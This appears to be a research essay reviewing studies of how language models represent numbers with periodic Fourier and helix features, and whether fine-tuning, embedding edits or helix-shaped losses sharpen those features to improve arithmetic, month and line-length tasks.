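The encoding of 108 consists of these six values, followed by zeros that pad it to the length of the model's vectors. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.36° apart on the period-1,000 circle, but that circle only has to identify the hundreds digit, because the circles with shorter periods give the last two digits. Digits after the decimal point use even shorter periods, such as 1 and 0.1.

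The model outputs numbers in a similar way, producing two values for each digit of the answer. A decoder compares each pair with ten points spaced 36° apart on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9. For 108, the three pairs should point to 36°, 0° and 288°. The model thus produces all the digits at once rather than one token at a time.

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues report that a 38-million-parameter Transformer trained from scratch with these embeddings did better than a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Llama model is more than thirty times as large and had been pretrained.

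The 2025 preprint describes how little data the small model needed. The task was to add numbers with six digits, three of them after the decimal point. With 3,200 training examples, the model was already ahead of the fine-tuned Llama, and with 6,400 it reached 99%. Models with ordinary embeddings, also trained from scratch, needed 409,600 examples to get that far, or 64 times as many. The preprint also compares the final accuracy of models trained from scratch with different encodings:

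| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication, products of up to eight digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier Number Embedding | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama's tokens, up to three digits each | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |

Periodic features are therefore enough for a model to learn accurate arithmetic without pretraining, but it is much less clear that they are why the model beat Llama. The hand-built encoding also puts each number in a single token and has its own decoder. Llama has to assemble its numbers from several tokens and write the answer in pieces from left to right. Some of Llama's disadvantage probably comes from this format rather than from flaws in its pretrained features.

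A control in the *FoNE* preprint comes closer to testing periodicity. It keeps one token per number but encodes the digits directly, so that 567 becomes (5, 6, 7). With the same data and model size, the control's best accuracy on decimal addition was 99.3% after 100 passes through the data, and the Fourier version exceeded that after six. Periodic features therefore made learning much faster, but a model could get nearly all the sums right without them.

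Part of the advantage also comes from how transformers rescale vectors, and has little to do with remainders. Transformers rescale their vectors to a standard size between layers, which makes (9, 9, 9) and (8, 8, 8) almost identical because they point in the same direction. A cosine and a sine store the digit as an angle, which rescaling doesn't change.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the periods. Using 2, 5 and 10 together worked as well as using 10 alone. A version with only period 5 solved 1.52% of the decimal additions, and one with only period 7 solved 3.64%. Period 5 alone gives the digits 2 and 7 the same encoding. These results confirm that the encoding has to identify every digit, but they don't show that period 10 is better than other encodings that meet this requirement.

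### An encoding without periods 5 and 10

At least one other encoding does. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, propose BitTokens, which represent a number by the 64 bits that computers use to store it: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significant digits. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on several number tasks at once, together with ordinary text. With BitTokens, the models were almost perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing numbers.

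This suggests that accurate arithmetic doesn't require periods 5 and 10, since nothing in a binary encoding repeats every five or ten numbers. Periodic features may still matter, because the encoding contains other periods. Among the whole numbers from 64 to 127, which share an exponent, one bit alternates between odd and even numbers, another changes every two numbers, and a third changes every four. These bits are square waves with periods of 2, 4 and 8.

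In the same tests, Fourier Number Embedding learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Kreitner and colleagues, who developed a rival method, give a mathematical reason for this. A network can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, with no separate step for carrying, but there is no such shortcut for multiplication. They argue that a network would in effect have to convert the circles back into digits, multiply the digits, handle the carries and encode the result again.

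Their numbers have up to 15 significant digits and range from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions, which may explain why the *FoNE* results for multiplication look so much better. Either way, a transplant that works for addition may not work as well for multiplication.

### Savings beyond the embeddings

An older study suggests that pretraining also helps in ways that have little to do with number embeddings. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) compared pretrained T5 models of 220 million and 3 billion parameters to the same models trained from scratch. T5 is a family of Google language models that take text as input and produce text as output. The pretrained models needed about a tenth as many examples to reach 100% accuracy on sums of numbers with up to 60 digits. No example was repeated during training, so memorising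 the training set could not explain the difference.

The benefit of pretrained number embeddings depends on how numbers are written. The most successful format in the study separates the digits and labels each with its place value, so 832 becomes "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". A model then needs only ten digit embeddings, and each digit appears very often even when training from scratch. Such a model has much less to gain from pretrained number embeddings than GPT-2-small, which had to learn hundreds of separate numbers. Pretraining alone also did not make up for a poor format. With 1,000 training examples and numbers in their usual form, the pretrained 220-million-parameter model failed completely on numbers of five or more digits. With place labels, its accuracy was close to 100% on numbers of up to 15 digits.

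The best evidence for savings elsewhere comes from other number bases. Nogueira and colleagues trained the 220-million-parameter model on 1,000 sums in each of four bases, with numbers equivalent to 15 decimal digits, and averaged the accuracy over five training sets:

| Base | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 99.3% |
| 19 | 0% | 97.6% |

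Digits repeat with period 3 in base 3 and period 19 in base 19. Features with periods 2, 5 and 10 match neither, yet the pretrained model did about as well in base 3 as in base 10 and only slightly worse in base 19. It is unlikely to have seen many sums in base 3 or 19 during pretraining. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps in some way other than memorisation. One possibility is that the model had already learned to match corresponding parts of two sequences in its layers, which it must do to find the digits with the same place label.

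1,000 examples were too few for any model trained from scratch, and their scores of zero make it impossible to say how much of the benefit this accounts for. Nogueira and colleagues also didn't measure Fourier features. But inherited decimal periods could not easily explain the results for bases 3 and 19.

These findings are compatible with the GPT-2 transplant because the two tasks are difficult for different reasons. In single-token addition, the model mainly has to learn how hundreds of symbols relate to one another, and a good embedding table supplies this information. A 60-digit sum involves few symbols, and the hard part is finding the right digits and passing on the carries, which the layers have to do.

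When a model inherits both pretrained embeddings and pretrained layers, the embeddings may let the layers start learning sooner. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models to predict sequences from random number generators. Each generator multiplies its current state by a constant, adds another constant, takes the remainder and scrambles the bits of the result. They trained a three-layer model on a generator with 2¹⁸ possible states, once from random weights and once from the weights of a model that had learned a generator with 2¹⁶ states. Throughout training, they measured how far the weights in each part of the model were from their final values.

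In both cases, the embeddings became usable first, and the deeper layers then began to change faster. With random starting weights, the embeddings took a long time to become usable. With inherited weights, they were usable almost immediately, even though the larger generator needed twice as many tokens and the embeddings of the new tokens started at random. Tao and Barkeshli think the inherited model learned faster because its embeddings were usable so early.

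The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model inherited its layers as well. The embeddings were also structured quite differently from those of language models, grouping numbers by the pattern of zeros in their binary form, which suits a generator that rotates bits. The general idea that layers learn faster once the embeddings fit the task seems to carry over to arithmetic, whether or not the fit involves Fourier features.

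## What fine-tuning does to the features, measured before and after

To see what fine-tuning does to features a model already has, we need to measure them in the same model before and after. The embedding experiments can't show this because they compare different models. Todd and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama adds the two inputs as ordinary numbers before converting the sum to a month, so its base-10 circles matter for this task even though a year has twelve months.

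### Month arithmetic before and after

The 1,074 questions combine each starting month with every offset (the number of months ahead) that keeps the sum of the month's number and the offset at 96 or less. For June, which is month 6, the offsets run from 1 to 90. The original model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly, and all its errors were on sums above 12. Few of these errors were due to the answer format, since the most likely next token was a month name for 99.3% of the questions, and four solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy only to 44.4%.

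Todd and colleagues trained LoRAs on the 210 questions with sums up to 24. The best, a rank-8 LoRA in the layer 3 MLP, raised accuracy on all 1,074 questions to 71.9%.

They trained Fourier probes on plain sums, applied them to the month questions at the last position in layer 18, and measured R², the fit to an ideal circle. For the sum of the two inputs, R² rose by an average of 0.23 at periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but by only about 0.04 at other periods. The old circles became cleaner and no new ones appeared, as expected if fine-tuning sharpens existing features.

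Layer 22 is a partial exception because periods 14, 25 and 33 also became clearer there, although they were weak or absent in the original model. All three are close to harmonics of period 100 (100/7, 100/4 and 100/3), so they may come from a change in the shape of an existing slow pattern. Todd and colleagues note these periods but don't investigate them.

The LoRA changed only layer 3, so the layer 18 MLP, which does the adding, kept its pretrained weights, as did all the later layers that turn the sum into a month. The whole improvement must therefore come from giving these layers better inputs. LoRAs placed after about layer 14 hardly helped. This surprised Todd and colleagues because Llama often computes the right sum even when it names the wrong month, so one would expect the later layers to need fixing. Perhaps the sum was clear enough to read in a plain addition problem but not clear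 enough to convert into a month.

The LoRA probably did not take the shortcut of removing whole years from the offset, for example by turning 25 months into 1. Subtracting 12 changes a number's remainder modulo 5 and modulo 10, so this shortcut should have worsened the circles' fit to the full sum, but the fit improved.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reuse the pretrained adder, but weaker evidence that it normally does, because a small LoRA in one early layer can do little else. When Todd and colleagues trained all 8 billion weights, accuracy reached 63.2%, and training only layers 16 to 31 gave 49.8%. Both models answered every question in the training range correctly, so the later layers can learn at least that part of the task on their own. The published measurements of the circles cover only the LoRAs.

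### Training on the circles alone

If cleaner circles cause the improvement, training a model to have them should raise its accuracy even if the training never uses the answers. In their second experiment, Todd and colleagues trained a "geometry LoRA" this way. Its loss depends only on where the starting month and the offset lie on eight planes in layer 18, one for each input at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The loss doesn't include the correct month or the sum.

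For each plane, the calculation begins by averaging the positions of all the questions that share a value v, such as an offset of 13. Call this average m(v). Its target is

t(v) = c + α · r₀ · Q · u(v)

Here u(v) is the ideal point for v on a circle of radius 1. On the period-5 plane, an offset of 13 belongs at 216°, together with 3 and 8. The matrix Q rotates or reflects the ideal circle to line it up with the original model's points, c is the centre of those points, and r₀ is their typical distance from it. The number α sets the size of the target circle relative to the original. The loss has two parts:

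L = L_mean + λ · L_spread

L_mean = average over v of ‖m(v) − t(v)‖² / r₀²

L_spread = (σ/σ₀ − τ)²

L_mean pulls each average towards its target. L_spread controls how widely individual questions scatter around their averages. It pushes the ratio σ/σ₀ towards a chosen value τ, where σ is the current scatter and σ₀ is the scatter in the original model. λ sets the weight of L_spread.

The best geometry LoRA has rank 1, with about 55,000 parameters in the MLP of layer 4. It used the same 210 training questions as the ordinary LoRA and did about as well:

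| Sum of the inputs | Original model | LoRA trained on answers | LoRA trained on circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 24 (training range) | 79.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 25 to 48 | 22.9% | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| 49 to 96 | 27.4% | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| All questions | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

The geometry LoRA's small lead means little, because both figures are the best of many configurations. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods averaged 62.8%.

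Two controls show that the improvement requires each number to be in its proper place on the planes that Llama already uses for numbers, and isn't a general benefit of extra training. With ideal circles on eight random planes, accuracy fell to 28.4%. It fell to 10.2%, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing, when the planes were right but the values were shuffled among the points.

### Cleaner circles or larger ones

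The geometry LoRA training made the features stronger as well as more regular, so "sharpening" describes only part of its effect. In the best configuration, α was 1.45 and τ was 1.25, so the target circles were 45% larger than the originals and the scatter could grow by 25%. Relative to the size of the circles, the scatter would shrink by only about 14%.

To help separate the two effects, Todd and colleagues also enlarged the original model's uneven arrangement of points without moving them onto a perfect circle. This raised accuracy to 61.9%, an increase equal to about 69% of the geometry LoRA's total gain. The perfect circle added the remaining 11.4 percentage points. Placing the values of both inputs at equal steps along straight lines did almost as well as the enlargement, at 60.5%. A large part of the benefit therefore comes from making the inputs easier to distinguish, and a smaller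 part is specific to circles.

Training only the period-2 features of the two inputs gave 63.0% accuracy. Parity alone can't identify a month, and a model that lacked only parity should have been right about half the time before training. Training on parity must therefore have improved other information too. Adding more planes raised accuracy up to period 20, but with more than six periods accuracy was lower than with period 2 alone.

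### Patching the cleaner circles into the original model

To test sharpening more strictly, Todd and colleagues gave the original model only the cleaner circles. For each question, they copied the fine-tuned model's coordinates on the eight planes into the original model at layer 18. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The result was the same whether the coordinates came from the LoRA trained on answers or the one trained on circles, and copying a random subspace of the same size did no worse.

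They then looked for the directions in which the two models differed most. They subtracted the original model's layer 18 vector from the fine-tuned model's vector for every question, and used singular value decomposition to rank the directions by how much of the difference each accounted for. Copying only the top directions worked much better:

| Copied into the original model at layer 18 | From the LoRA trained on answers | From the LoRA trained on circles |
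|---|---|---|
| Top direction | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| Top 16 directions | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| Top 64 directions | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% | 37.2% |

The top 16 of 4,096 directions recover 82% of the gain from the LoRA trained on answers and 88% of the gain from the one trained on circles.

To find out what these 16 directions carry, Todd and colleagues replaced each question's coordinates with an average. When they averaged over questions with the same sum, the original model still reached 62.9% with coordinates from the LoRA trained on answers and 60.5% with those from the geometry LoRA. Averaging over questions with the same offset gave 38.5% and 22.2%, and averaging over those with the same starting month gave 31.8% and 20.7%. The useful part of the change is therefore mostly a clearer representation of the sum, even though the offset accounts for more of the variation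 in the difference between the models (for the geometry LoRA, 64% against 44% for the sum).

### Why the circles alone did so little

The failed patch is weaker evidence against sharpening than it looks, because it tested different circles from the main measurement. The 0.23 rise in R² was for the sum, while the eight patched planes encode the starting month and the offset. Todd and colleagues report no experiment that patches the sum's planes.

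Timing is probably the simplest explanation for why training on these planes works and patching them doesn't. Feucht and colleagues found that patching an input mostly fails once the layer 18 MLP has acted. Todd and colleagues seem to have patched after that point, since the vectors they copied already contain a usable sum. If so, they corrected the inputs after Llama had added them. The geometry LoRA acts in layer 4, so it can improve the same circles before Llama adds the inputs.

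Todd and colleagues correctly conclude that the cleaner sum lies outside the planes they trained. But those planes were only for the inputs, so the finding doesn't settle how much of the sum lies in its own Fourier planes. The sum's own planes might not carry the whole improvement either, because Feucht and colleagues could steer Llama's answers with them only by making the circles ten times their normal size.

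It is also possible that the cleaner circles are mostly a by-product of the LoRA in layer 3 or 4 improving the sum in some other way. The geometry LoRA is evidence against this for the inputs, because training on their circles was enough to produce the gain. But training on a feature can change much else in a model, as the parity result suggests.

Two more patches would greatly help decide between these explanations. One would copy the input planes just before the layer 18 MLP, and the other the sum's planes just after it. If both left accuracy near 36%, the case that sharpening is the cause would be weak.

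The original model's later layers could already use the copied sum to give the right answer, so these results don't suggest that Llama learned a new way to find the month. Any new connection must be earlier in the model, where the LoRA changed how layer 3 or 4 responds to its input.

### Counting characters to break lines

Todd and colleagues repeated the comparison on a counting task. They took web documents, removed the line breaks and wrapped the text to a fixed width of up to 300 characters. To break the next line in the right place, Llama has to infer the width from the earlier lines and track how many characters it has written since the last break.

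In layer 5, the vectors for this count lie roughly along a helix. Unlike the number helix, it makes a single turn in about 155 characters, so it doesn't use periods 2, 5 or 10. The researchers trained one LoRA to predict the text, including its line breaks, and another to bring the count closer to an ideal helix. Both changed layers 0 to 5 and used text up to 150 characters wide.

| | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
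|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| LoRA trained on the text | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| LoRA trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

The LoRA that hardly changed the helix had a lower error than the one with a nearly perfect helix. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently improved something other than the shape of the count, such as how Llama infers the width or compares the count with it. The error fell most, from 32.9 to 6.8 characters, with only one to three earlier lines in the context. This would be expected if the model had become better at inferring the width from little evidence.

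Training on the helix still removed nearly half of the original error, but the helical shape contributed little. Training a linear probe to read the count directly, with no helix, gave an error of 7.9. Even an ideal helix in three random dimensions brought the error down to 10.6. On the months task, by contrast, training on random planes made Llama worse.

Patching failed again, with the helix coordinates from either LoRA reducing the original model's error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Timing is a less convincing explanation here, because most of the computation happens after layer 5. A better explanation is that the probes found directions that Llama doesn't use much. Removing the helix directions from the original model had little effect at widths up to 150, while removing the three main directions of variation in the count raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

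The directions that changed most were also less useful here than in the months task. At layer 5, copying the top 64 left the error at 13.6, and it took 1,024 directions to recover 68% of the geometry LoRA's gain. Between layers 14 and 20, 64 directions recovered about the same share. The improvement is spread across many directions at first and becomes concentrated in fewer as later layers process it.

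The helix training also lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 62.5% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and from 52.5% to 49.8% on GSM8K's word problems. The months LoRAs caused almost no such drops.

### Repairing number embeddings

Editing features directly has worked in at least one case. Kadlčík and colleagues repaired four irregular number embeddings in Llama 3 1B, which removed about a quarter of the errors on additions involving those numbers and about a tenth of the errors on multiplications. They describe the scale of the experiment as "anecdotal".

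The repair may have worked better than the patches for several reasons:

- It changed the numbers before the first layer, so every later step could use the corrected version. The months patch probably came after the addition.
- It could change more of each vector. The probe reads 100 dimensions of an embedding, whereas the months patch covered 14 and the line-break patch covered three.
- The four embeddings were outliers in an otherwise regular set. In the months task, the original circles were already roughly right, so there was less to correct in each one.

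The repair resembles training on circles more than patching them, because the repair and the training both let the whole computation respond to better inputs. On this reading, the results agree fairly well. However, Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings until a probe could identify the exact numbers, so the repair may have restored information about size as well as periodic features.

In follow-up work, Štefánik and colleagues edited the representation of the answer instead. They trained sinusoidal probes to read the result of a calculation from the upper layers of three models, and built an ideal vector for each result from 0 to 999. Whenever a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed the ideal vector for the correct answer into its activations. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors.

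These figures are weak evidence for sharpening because the edit supplies the correct answer and because they come from the best layer and mixing ratio for each task. The experiment does show that later layers can often use an answer in sinusoidal form. A fairer test would move each activation to the nearest point on the ideal pattern, whether or not that point was the right answer.

### What is known about addition itself

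There appears to be no published study that measures a model's periodic features before and after ordinary fine-tuning on sums such as 15 + 93. The months task includes addition but also requires a conversion that Llama often gets wrong, and the line-break task has no base-10 periods.

The closest evidence comes from Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*. They fine-tuned partly pretrained versions of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models on two-digit addition, with and without an extra loss that pulls the numbers towards a helix:

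L = L_task + λ · (1 − CKA(H, F))

L_task is the usual loss on the answer. H contains the model's vectors for the numbers 10 to 99, and F contains their ideal positions on a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares how the numbers relate to one another in H and in F. It equals 1 when the two have the same shape, ignoring shifts, rotations and overall size. Hong and colleagues averaged the CKA term over four layers in the first half of each model.

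The helix term helped most with models that were still learning to add. One was a version of OLMo-2-7B trained on only 9 billion tokens of text. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it on 7,000 pairs of numbers. After ten passes through the data, it solved 99.9% of new problems with the helix term and 61.9% without it. Ordinary fine-tuning took about five times as long to reach 90% and ended at about 95% after 30 passes. With a helix that assigned the numbers to the wrong points, the model stayed below 50% through ten passes.

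They also trained with targets that keep only some properties of the helix. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on 1,500 pairs. The column headings give each model's size and how much text it had been trained on.

| Target | 1B, 42 billion tokens | 7B, 42 billion tokens | 7B, 84 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full helix | +29.5 | +10.8 | +9.9 |
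| Separate tens and units digits | +10.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| Separable remainders only | +7.3 | +4.1 | +4.2 |
| Fourier spikes without separable remainders | −2.4 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

Fu and colleagues compared a model that had readable remainders with one that had only spikes, but the two models also differed in other ways. This experiment uses the same starting model in every row, so it is much better evidence that usable remainders help a model learn to add. The full helix helps more than remainders alone, probably because it also encodes size and gives each number a regular place.

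The benefit disappeared in models that were better at adding. At all four OLMo-2 sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the helix term lowered accuracy once ordinary fine-tuning could reach more than about 80%. For OLMo-2-7B after 210 billion tokens, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. If blurred circles were still limiting these models, making the circles more regular should have helped. A capable model may instead rely on details of its number vectors that a simple helix leaves out.

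The effect of a more regular helix on accuracy also depends on the operation. When Hong and colleagues trained the 7B model with 42 billion tokens on three operations together, the helix term raised accuracy by 13.0 points on addition and 18.9 on subtraction, but lowered it by 11.8 on multiplication. Unlike multiplication, addition and subtraction move a number along the helix by a fixed amount.

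Hong and colleagues also found that imposing the helix only at inference, without training, did not help. This matches the failed patches in Llama. For addition, as for months, a regular shape seems to help mainly when training can adapt the rest of the model to it. Their study compares fine-tuning with and without a helix term, so it doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning on sums makes the circles cleaner. One could test this by running the mod-T and Fourier probes on GPT-2-XL or Llama before and after training on plain addition, then patching the sum's planes from one version into the other.
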